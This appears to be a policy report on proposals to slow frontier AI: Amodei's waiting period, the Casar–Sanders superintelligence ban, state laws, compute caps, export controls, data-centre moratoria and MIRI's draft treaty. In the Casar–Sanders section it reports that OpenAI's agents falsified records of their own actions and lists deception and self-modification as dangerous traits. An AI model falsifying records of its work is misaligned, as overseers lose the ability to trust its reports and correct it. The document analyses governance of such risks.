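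Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had introduced a similar measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the US Senate in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme for the most advanced systems. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, violators would pay at least $1 million a day. That is little for a frontier company. In the two-developer game with a $1 trillion prize, only a fine above $210 billion removed the temptation to race, and a fine at the bill's minimum rate would take 575 years to reach that amount. A regulator would therefore have to rely on its power to stop a release.

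Requiring tests before release slows a company only if the tests take extra time or the model fails them. If testing takes four weeks and the company would have spent those weeks preparing the launch anyway, the launch isn't delayed. A more serious gap is that a developer can still use a model that hasn't been approved for release to help build the next one. Unless the law counts internal use as deployment, companies' internal models could get further and further ahead of what the public and regulators have seen.

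Liability needs no new agency, since courts already award damages against companies that fail to take reasonable care. It encourages caution in proportion to the damages a company expects to pay, which can be far less than the harm from an enormous disaster. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell it, but no damages can compensate for human extinction.

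In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that complying with those laws should not be enough to free a company from liability. He also said that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz agreed on both points.

### Amodei's waiting period

The most unusual of Amodei's five principles for legislation is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a new frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. The principles on risk assessment and testing resemble his June proposal, but the speed limit would regulate what a company does with a model before anyone outside has used it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports his view that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could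 do so "in the near future".

Suppose a company finishes training a model, A, on 1 March 2027 and wants to build a successor, B. Under a 90-day rule, A may not help with B until 30 May. If the law followed Anthropic's 14-day version, staff could use A for safety and security work in the meantime. They could also keep designing B with the older model A replaces, so the research would continue at its old speed.

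Say B needs 180 days of work at that speed, and using A would double the speed. Without the rule, B is ready in 90 days, on 30 May. With the rule, staff do half the work without A by 30 May and the other half with A in the next 45 days. B is ready on 14 July, so the 90-day wait delays it by 45 days. For other speed-ups, the table gives the number of days until B is ready.

| How much A speeds up research | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
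|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 144 | 147 | 156 | 162 |
| 2 times | 90 | 97 | 120 | 135 |
| 5 times | 36 | 47 | 84 | 108 |
| 10 times | 18 | 31 | 72 | 99 |

The delay equals the waiting period multiplied by (1 − 1/k), where k is the speed-up. The delay is small when a new model is only slightly more useful than the old one, and approaches the full waiting period when the new model is far better. A fixed waiting period would therefore have the greatest effect during the runaway progress it is meant to prevent, and would burden companies little before then.

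At present, the effect would probably be modest. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to the Straits Times. If that figure measures the help from all AI tools together, one new model adds less than that over its predecessor, so the closest estimate may be the first row of the table, where a 90-day wait delays the next model by 18 days.

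Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay progress by at most 12 weeks, a total Häggström reached by adding up the waits for six generations of models. If each generation doubled the speed of research, the total would be six weeks. Six waits of 90 days would delay progress by up to 18 months, or nine months with the same doubling. That is much closer to the year or two that Amodei wants, but Häggström would still think it inadequate because he wants AI development to stop.

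All these figures assume the company has nothing useful to do without A. Developers often work on several generations at once, and if B's design is finished and its long pretraining run has begun, much of the wait might not delay anything.

A company could also evade the rule. It could use an unfinished version of A for research during training, before the 90 days began. It could declare the training finished, let the 90 days pass, and then make A much more capable with a short round of reinforcement learning. It could train a smaller model on A's answers, which might not count as a frontier model. And it could describe much of its ordinary development as safety work, since much safety research also makes models more useful. A law could deal with the first three by covering unfinished versions, restarting the wait after substantial further training, and treating models that learn from A as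 if they were A. Dealing with the fourth would require an inspector to judge the purpose of each project. The inspector would need records of what A did each day, which is the best argument for combining the wait with evaluators inside the company.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Karpf had complained in September that the earlier ones had "the vague shape of a good idea" but did not hold up in the details. The new ones at least specify a period of 90 days. Mowshowitz has a more basic objection. He thinks Amodei has to believe that competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic's whole strategy would be unjustifiable. If that belief is wrong, a company could test carefully for all 90 days and still build something it could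 not control.

Other critics fear that any wait would help China. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The lead he describes is seldom longer than a year, so his answer is more convincing for one or two waits than for six.

### The Casar–Sanders bill

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. Sanders's Senate office announced their bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and they released the text on 23 September. Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", as Common Dreams reported.

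The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's definition as covering any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The sponsors' early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), was broader and included systems that only match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so.

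The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

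The threshold is low enough that the bill would stop companies from training models that the 2023 open letter would have allowed, since outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations. But a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Carlsmith's source estimated, a developer using 10^25 operations in late 2026 could train a model that would have taken about 45 times as many when GPT-4 came out. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold or find a better measure.

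Nobody can say how long the pause would last, because "fully staffed" depends on the president, the Senate and the budget. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, the Senate took three years to confirm its first director. A president who disliked the new department could prolong the pause by not staffing it, while one who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue lenient rules. The second seems more likely under Trump.

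Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Unlike a fine, dissolution would outweigh almost any gain from racing, if the company expected the government to enforce it. Prosecutors might hesitate to dissolve a large employer over a dispute about what "most domains or tasks" means.

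The bill's definition of superintelligence has the same weakness as the 2025 statement's prohibition, because an inspector can confirm that a system is superintelligent only once it exists. To address this, the bill lists "precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with these traits, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. Treating a trait as a warning sign would lead to an inspection, but a ban could cover products already on sale.

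Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) attacks the bill on this point, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the forbidden traits. The objection is strong if the list amounts to a ban. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions, and it would be hard to argue in court that this was not deceiving humans. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, but narrower wording would reassure people more.

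Some people who fear advanced AI also oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and he has wanted an AI agency since at least 2023. But he objects to a ban that is permanent and applies only to the United States. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address the concern that China might carry on. The bill responds to that concern by making it American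 policy to seek a worldwide ban.

In support of the bill, Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, said he was speaking for himself and that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

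Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence had no number when its sponsors released it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Common Dreams contrasts it with a weaker proposal, the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, which relies on voluntary standards. In March, Sanders had also proposed a bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggests that the ban, even if it fails, shows that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policy.

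### What existing laws do about pace

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state hold back dangerous AI models. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a model down completely. They could not have released it, or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

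Its successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is mostly about transparency. It uses the same compute threshold, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not let officials delay a training run or refuse permission for a release.

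SB 53 affects pace indirectly, because a company must follow the framework it publishes. If the framework contains a promise to pause, breaking that promise is illegal. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons, so the law also gives companies a motive to promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally within two months of SB 53 taking effect, though there is no evidence that the law caused this.

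New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to SB 53, although the final law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Amodei also counts Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency laws Anthropic helped to pass, and he now considers such laws insufficient.

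California may go further. Cappelletti reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

The European Union has the strongest powers of these jurisdictions. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, protect it against theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released earlier. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing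 job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay doesn't affect the duties on frontier models.

An American company might delay a release to avoid an order to withdraw the model from Europe, which would be expensive. However, the EU AI Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. A company in San Francisco could train a model and use it to build a better one without ever selling either in Europe.

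### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same matter. It could affect a slowdown more than the details of any single state law, because Congress could bar all states from requiring a waiting period or a licence, even if it required neither itself.

In 2025, House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Amodei campaigned against the ban because it offered no federal rules in return. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration still needs the courts or Congress to block those laws.

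Supporters of pre-emption have a reasonable case. A frontier model is the same product in all fifty states, and a company that has to satisfy several regulators may spend more on lawyers than on safety. Small companies would find it hardest to comply. California could also set policy for people who cannot vote there, on a subject that affects national security.

The case against pre-emption is that a federal law written in 2027 would reflect what legislators knew then, and if it also barred the states from going further, the whole country would be stuck with it until Congress acted again. Amodei wants a federal law to be "primarily" a minimum, with states free to exceed it in most areas. Mowshowitz would accept pre-emption for subjects such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but for frontier models only on the specific points that the federal law covers.

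That leaves room for a bargain in which companies get uniform rules and safety advocates get federal testing. The bargain could slow AI development or not, depending on its wording. A federal law that pre-empted all state laws on "frontier AI safety" but required only published reports would make a slowdown less likely than having no federal law.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Congress changes hands in January 2027, as Newsweek reported on 30 November 2026. Any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse, including Hawley's and the Casar–Sanders bill, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump will remain president until January 2029 and can veto any bill the new Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A law that slows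 AI development therefore needs either Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans to override his veto.

Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and his administration favours voluntary measures such as the White House Accord. But the administration has not opposed every government role. In June Amodei thanked it for an executive order that he thought was a small step in the right direction, though it did not go far enough.

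AI also divides the parties less neatly than most subjects do. Hawley's testing bill has supporters from both parties, and in September Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Several Democrats who may run for president in 2028 have hurried to publish AI plans. But politicians who worry about AI may still disagree about which laws to pass. Republicans who would vote for tests might not vote for a new cabinet department, and many Democrats would refuse to give up state laws in exchange for weak federal ones.

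Release conditions are the most practical of the four kinds of law. Some Republicans already support one, an existing department could run the tests, and no company can secretly sell a model to millions of people. Liability is already in place, so its supporters mainly have to stop Congress from weakening it. A waiting period would be easy to add to a testing law, and a leading developer supports it, but inspectors could enforce it only with continuous access to the company's internal records. The Casar–Sanders bill would need a new department, criminal courts willing to apply a disputed definition, and a president who accepts that the United States should stop first. Its pause would be easier to enforce than its ban, because training runs above 10^25 operations need a lot of chips and electricity.

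Congress is therefore most likely to pass the kind of law that would slow development least. A release test would still help somewhat with a later slowdown, since it would give the government trained evaluators, legal access to models and a list of who is building them. Legislators could then add a waiting period with a short amendment, which would take much less time than creating a regulator during a crisis.

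## Limits on chips and data centres

Inspectors can count chips, though they may struggle to tell safety research from capability research. AI chips are also expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. For these reasons, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper written at MIRI, argues that governments could enforce a limit on training. At the paper's prices, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $310 million in 2025. They draw roughly as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, which makes them hard to run in secret.

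### From chip-making machines to data centres

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and each depends on suppliers that are just as hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely to Nvidia's designs. A government could intervene at any stage of this supply chain.

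| Link | Main companies | What a regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | ASML | Refuse export licences for machines, parts and repairs |
| Chip factories | TSMC, Samsung | Make factories check who designed a chip and who will use it |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | License sales |
| Chip design and sale | Nvidia, AMD, Google | License sales and register the owner of each chip |
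| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Refuse planning permission or a grid connection, or inspect the site |
| Cloud rental | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Identify customers and cap how much they rent |

Controls at the top of the table involve the fewest companies but take the longest to work. A ban on selling chipmaking machines reduces the supply of chips only years later and does not affect chips already in use. Controls at the bottom work faster and can treat customers differently, but officials have many more sites to watch. The United States can also apply its controls to companies abroad, because it claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology.

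### Caps on training

A training cap limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one model. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand H100s would then do 4 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in 29 days. Anyone who knows how many chips a company has and how long it ran them can therefore calculate the most training it could have done.

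*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the existing threshold rules rely on figures from developers, and that regulators have no independent technical means of checking those figures.

Advocates of a cap disagree about where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would make training illegal above a set number of computing operations. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24, another proposal has 10^25, and two have 10^27. The lowest limit would forbid training models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The highest might not have blocked any training until recently. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the first model above 10^26 appeared in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

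Like the threshold in the Casar–Sanders bill, any fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, a developer who trains at a cap of 10^25 operations will get as much out of them after one year as from 3 × 10^25 today, and after two years as much as from 9 × 10^25.

The measured rates are mostly higher than that, and very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In that estimate, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, though its results for individual model families range from 1 to 50. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance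 that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Effective training allowed after two years | Time until a cap of 10^24 allows what takes 10^26 today |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 7 times the cap | 4.7 years |
| 3 times | 9 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.6 years |
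| 10 times | 100 times | 2 years |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 1.1 years |

MIRI's figure measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability. This makes it relevant to a cap set below the frontier, where everyone would be trying to match existing models with less compute. But such estimates fit trend lines to only a handful of models, and Epoch AI warns that the method sometimes gives absurdly high results.

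All these rates are for training. The price of using a finished model is also falling, partly because chips are getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) adjusts for falling hardware prices to isolate the part of the decline due to better algorithms, which *Efficiency vs Capability* puts at a factor of 3.2 a year. A price war between suppliers could make models much cheaper to use without helping anyone train a better one under a cap, so a regulator who lowered the cap in line with prices would be using the wrong measure.

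A cap on compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. By Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the best ideas improve efficiency more in larger runs, some of the measured progress comes from growth in compute and would stop when that growth stopped. However, the experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs, and reaching 10^23 operations required extrapolating across five orders of magnitude.

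A rough estimate of the delay assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute (compute multiplied by efficiency) brings the same gain in ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year without a cap and sixfold with a cap at today's frontier. Two years under the cap would then bring about as much progress as 13 months without it, a delay of 11 months. If efficiency only tripled each year, the delay would be 14 months. A cap well below the frontier would delay progress for longer, because developers would first have to catch up with the models they already had. At the sixfold rate, that would take 2.6 years under the cap of 10^24.

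Those estimates assume that developers don't try to get around the rule. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to get frontier ability from a model that stays under a threshold: training a smaller existing model further, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model after training, and letting it compute for longer on each question. The last needs no extra training, and none of the threshold rules in the comparison covers the computing power a model uses to answer. A law could cover the first three by counting all the compute that went into a model and the models it was built from.

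A government can also lower the cap as efficiency improves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the EU, where the Commission can update the threshold without a full vote in Parliament. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the Commission would have to cut the threshold by about 14% every month to keep pace. Each cut would affect smaller developers, including universities and companies with no interest in superintelligence, so opposition would probably grow as the cap fell.

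### Export controls

Export controls limit who can buy the hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 a Federal Register notice relaxed the restrictions on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Officials had refused licences by default, and now they judge each application separately. The seller has to certify, among other things, that American customers have enough of the chips and that the buyer has adequate security.

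The latest rule, from November 2026, is stricter. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not legally buy. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop this, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls and issued the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, and several sites count as one only if their operators link them. About 760 H100s could do 10^24 operations in about 38 days but would need a year to reach 10^25, so Chinese customers can still rent enough at one site for a medium-sized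 model.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials feared that buyers would pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the shipment.

Officials had good reason to worry about smuggling, but nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that reached China. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) described a trade worth billions of dollars. At 2025 prices, $1 billion buys about 32,000 H100s, enough to do 10^25 operations in nine days.

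McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. In October 2023 the United States barred chip sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later, a new Singaporean company took ownership of Megaspeed. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it secured a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and borrowed billions. It bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have not yet established what others at Nvidia knew.

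The licensing system also has weaknesses. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be vacant. These failures matter for training caps too, because a regulator can calculate the most a company could have trained only if somebody knows where the chips are.

The controls have probably limited Chinese developers' access to compute while speeding up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that could eventually make the controls useless. Mills reports that Chinese manufacturers supplied 41% of the chips for China's AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. The controls gave those manufacturers a protected market, and American officials have no say over who buys from them. Market shares don't measure how many chips China has in total,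 though, and it may well have far fewer than it would have bought freely. Congress is considering a response to the growth of China's chip industry, the MATCH Act, which would ban sales to China of an older but still important type of ASML chipmaking machine. McGuire expects it to pass by the end of the year.

Export controls do little to delay the frontier, because the leading companies are American and can buy chips that China cannot. But the controls could give the United States longer to pause before China caught up. Scher and colleagues thought that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader that halts and a rival that is six months behind. The rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it had been learning much of what it knew from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If the rival had as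 much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Keeping chips from the rival therefore lengthens the safe pause by up to 7.6 months in this example, although Gan took the inputs from a scenario and did not estimate them for real countries.

This explains why people who want a slowdown and people who want to win a race often support the same controls, though they disagree about what to do with the lead. If the American companies use it to develop AI faster, export controls give the world no extra time.

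### Moratoria on data centres

A data-centre moratorium stops new construction for any customer. Sanders proposed a federal one, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House. The moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The sponsors are using it partly as leverage, since it would give the AI industry a reason to want such a law. But the industry might get a weak law, which would also end the moratorium.

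Congress showed little interest in a moratorium at first. In July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a House committee was about to vote on data centre energy legislation without one. Support has grown since then. Frank Pallone, the committee's top Democrat, has backed a moratorium, and a group of Democrats held a press conference for the moratorium bill on 17 November, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). Two of them had just won their seats in midterm elections that gave their party control of both chambers. The president supports more construction and could veto the bill.

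Many supporters want a moratorium for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The campaign group Food & Water Watch, in its petition *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, objects that data centres raise electricity bills, use scarce water and burn more fossil fuel. It warns that without regulation their energy demand will triple by 2028. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine complained about energy prices, dirty air and strain on the grid. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* also cites a more general distrust of AI and large technology companies, whose data centres are the part of the industry people can see from their homes.

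These motives have also produced local bans, which are easier to pass because towns and counties control land use. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting new data centres for a year after residents feared for their drinking water. The same month, Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of a large project in the Arizona desert. The developer went ahead outside the city limits with a cooling system that needs much less water. This met one of the residents' main objections but did not slow AI. A company could often satisfy local opponents by paying for its own power and recycling its water, so a coalition built on these complaints might shrink just as a slowdown became urgent.

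A construction ban also takes time to work. Large data centres take one to two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A ban that spared projects already under way would have little effect until those were complete. Meanwhile, companies could replace old chips with faster ones in their existing buildings. The LessWrong essay *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that developers would also invest in using existing compute better. It concludes that a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only months.

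A longer restriction could do much more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures AI ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If a moratorium halved the growth of compute for two years and progress slowed immediately, AI would fall a year behind where it would have been.

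Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In the model's projection, agents that can do a month's work arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay is seven years for agents that succeed 80% of the time. Tests on two families of language models were broadly consistent with the theory. But the model assumes that new algorithms depend on compute for experiments and not on the supply of researchers. If AI systems can do the research without a matching increase in compute, as people who fear recursive self-improvement expect, the delay could be much shorter. In that case, a moratorium would be more useful before AI takes over the research than after.

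Critics, including *Resolved*, a commentary written for debaters, say that a national moratorium would mostly move construction abroad. *Resolved* adds that developers would build more small data centres at home. The economics support their argument about construction moving abroad. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and says that investors care more about how quickly they can connect to power than about energy prices or tax breaks. A company facing an indefinite wait in Virginia would have good reason to build in Brazil or Malaysia, where American inspectors would find it harder to see how the chips were being used.

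Advocates can reply that data centres abroad still need the same chips. Washington could use its existing system to refuse chip licences for any country without a similar moratorium, but it would have to remove the November rule's exemption for American companies, which currently allows the move abroad that critics describe. Moving would also take time, because a new site needs land, power and staff. Chinese developers are harder to restrict this way because they increasingly use Chinese chips.

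The other common objection is that a moratorium does not target dangerous work. Companies use the same chips to serve customers, train new models and run safety experiments. A company short of chips could cut back on customers or safety without reducing capability research. Brookings argues for oversight of data centres instead of a ban. Supporters of a moratorium answer that a blunt rule is easier to enforce, because construction sites are easy to see. Some also think a moratorium would show other governments that the United States was serious about limits, and make later restrictions easier to pass.

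A narrower rule could cap the compute a company uses to develop new models and leave it free to serve customers. This would cause less economic damage and a smaller overhang than a moratorium, because construction could continue. But an inspector would have to know both how many chips each data centre had and what they were doing.

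## An international agreement and how it could be checked

If one country limits its chips and data centres, developers can train models elsewhere, so plans for a long slowdown usually include an international agreement. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement with fifteen articles and notes on each. It would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They admit that no government is ready to sign. But even a much milder agreement between the United States and China would raise many of the same questions, such as who may inspect whose data centres and what happens to a country that cheats.

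### What the MIRI draft would limit

The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must show inspectors its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The agreement's technical staff can pause the run later if the model shows worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 need no permission.

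By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap, and people had downloaded many of them. Under the agreement, anyone could keep using these models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Any group of connected AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them to serve customers. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require approval, and a broken chip would count as working until somebody certified its destruction.

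The limit of 16 is meant to slow cheating. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes need to reach the draft's cap, and to reach 10^26 operations, a total that developers first passed in 2025. Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second. That is more than twice the rate used earlier for 10,000 H100s, because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic.

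| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 | When inspectors should have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

The last column comes from an appendix to the draft and conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the main text. The appendix is more believable. Large data centres are easy to find, but Scher and colleagues expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to locate.

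A cap on compute weakens as algorithms improve, so the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, though research on uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations that seemed likely to break the rules. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, by the draft's estimate, so governments could keep track of many of them. The research restrictions still look like the hardest part of the draft to enforce, because millions of people know the basics and a few of them could work on a new approach with ordinary computers.

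In August 2025 it was reasonable to assume that people could safely keep running existing models, because those models could not do much AI research. METR's November finding about AI's help with research at Anthropic suggests that this is no longer true. An agreement signed now would also have to control what people use finished models for, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder and more invasive than watching for new training runs.

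### Who would run it

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and all members would have to consent to every decision. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the chip register, organise inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its Director-General could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Both governments would also check compliance with their own spies and satellites, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned.

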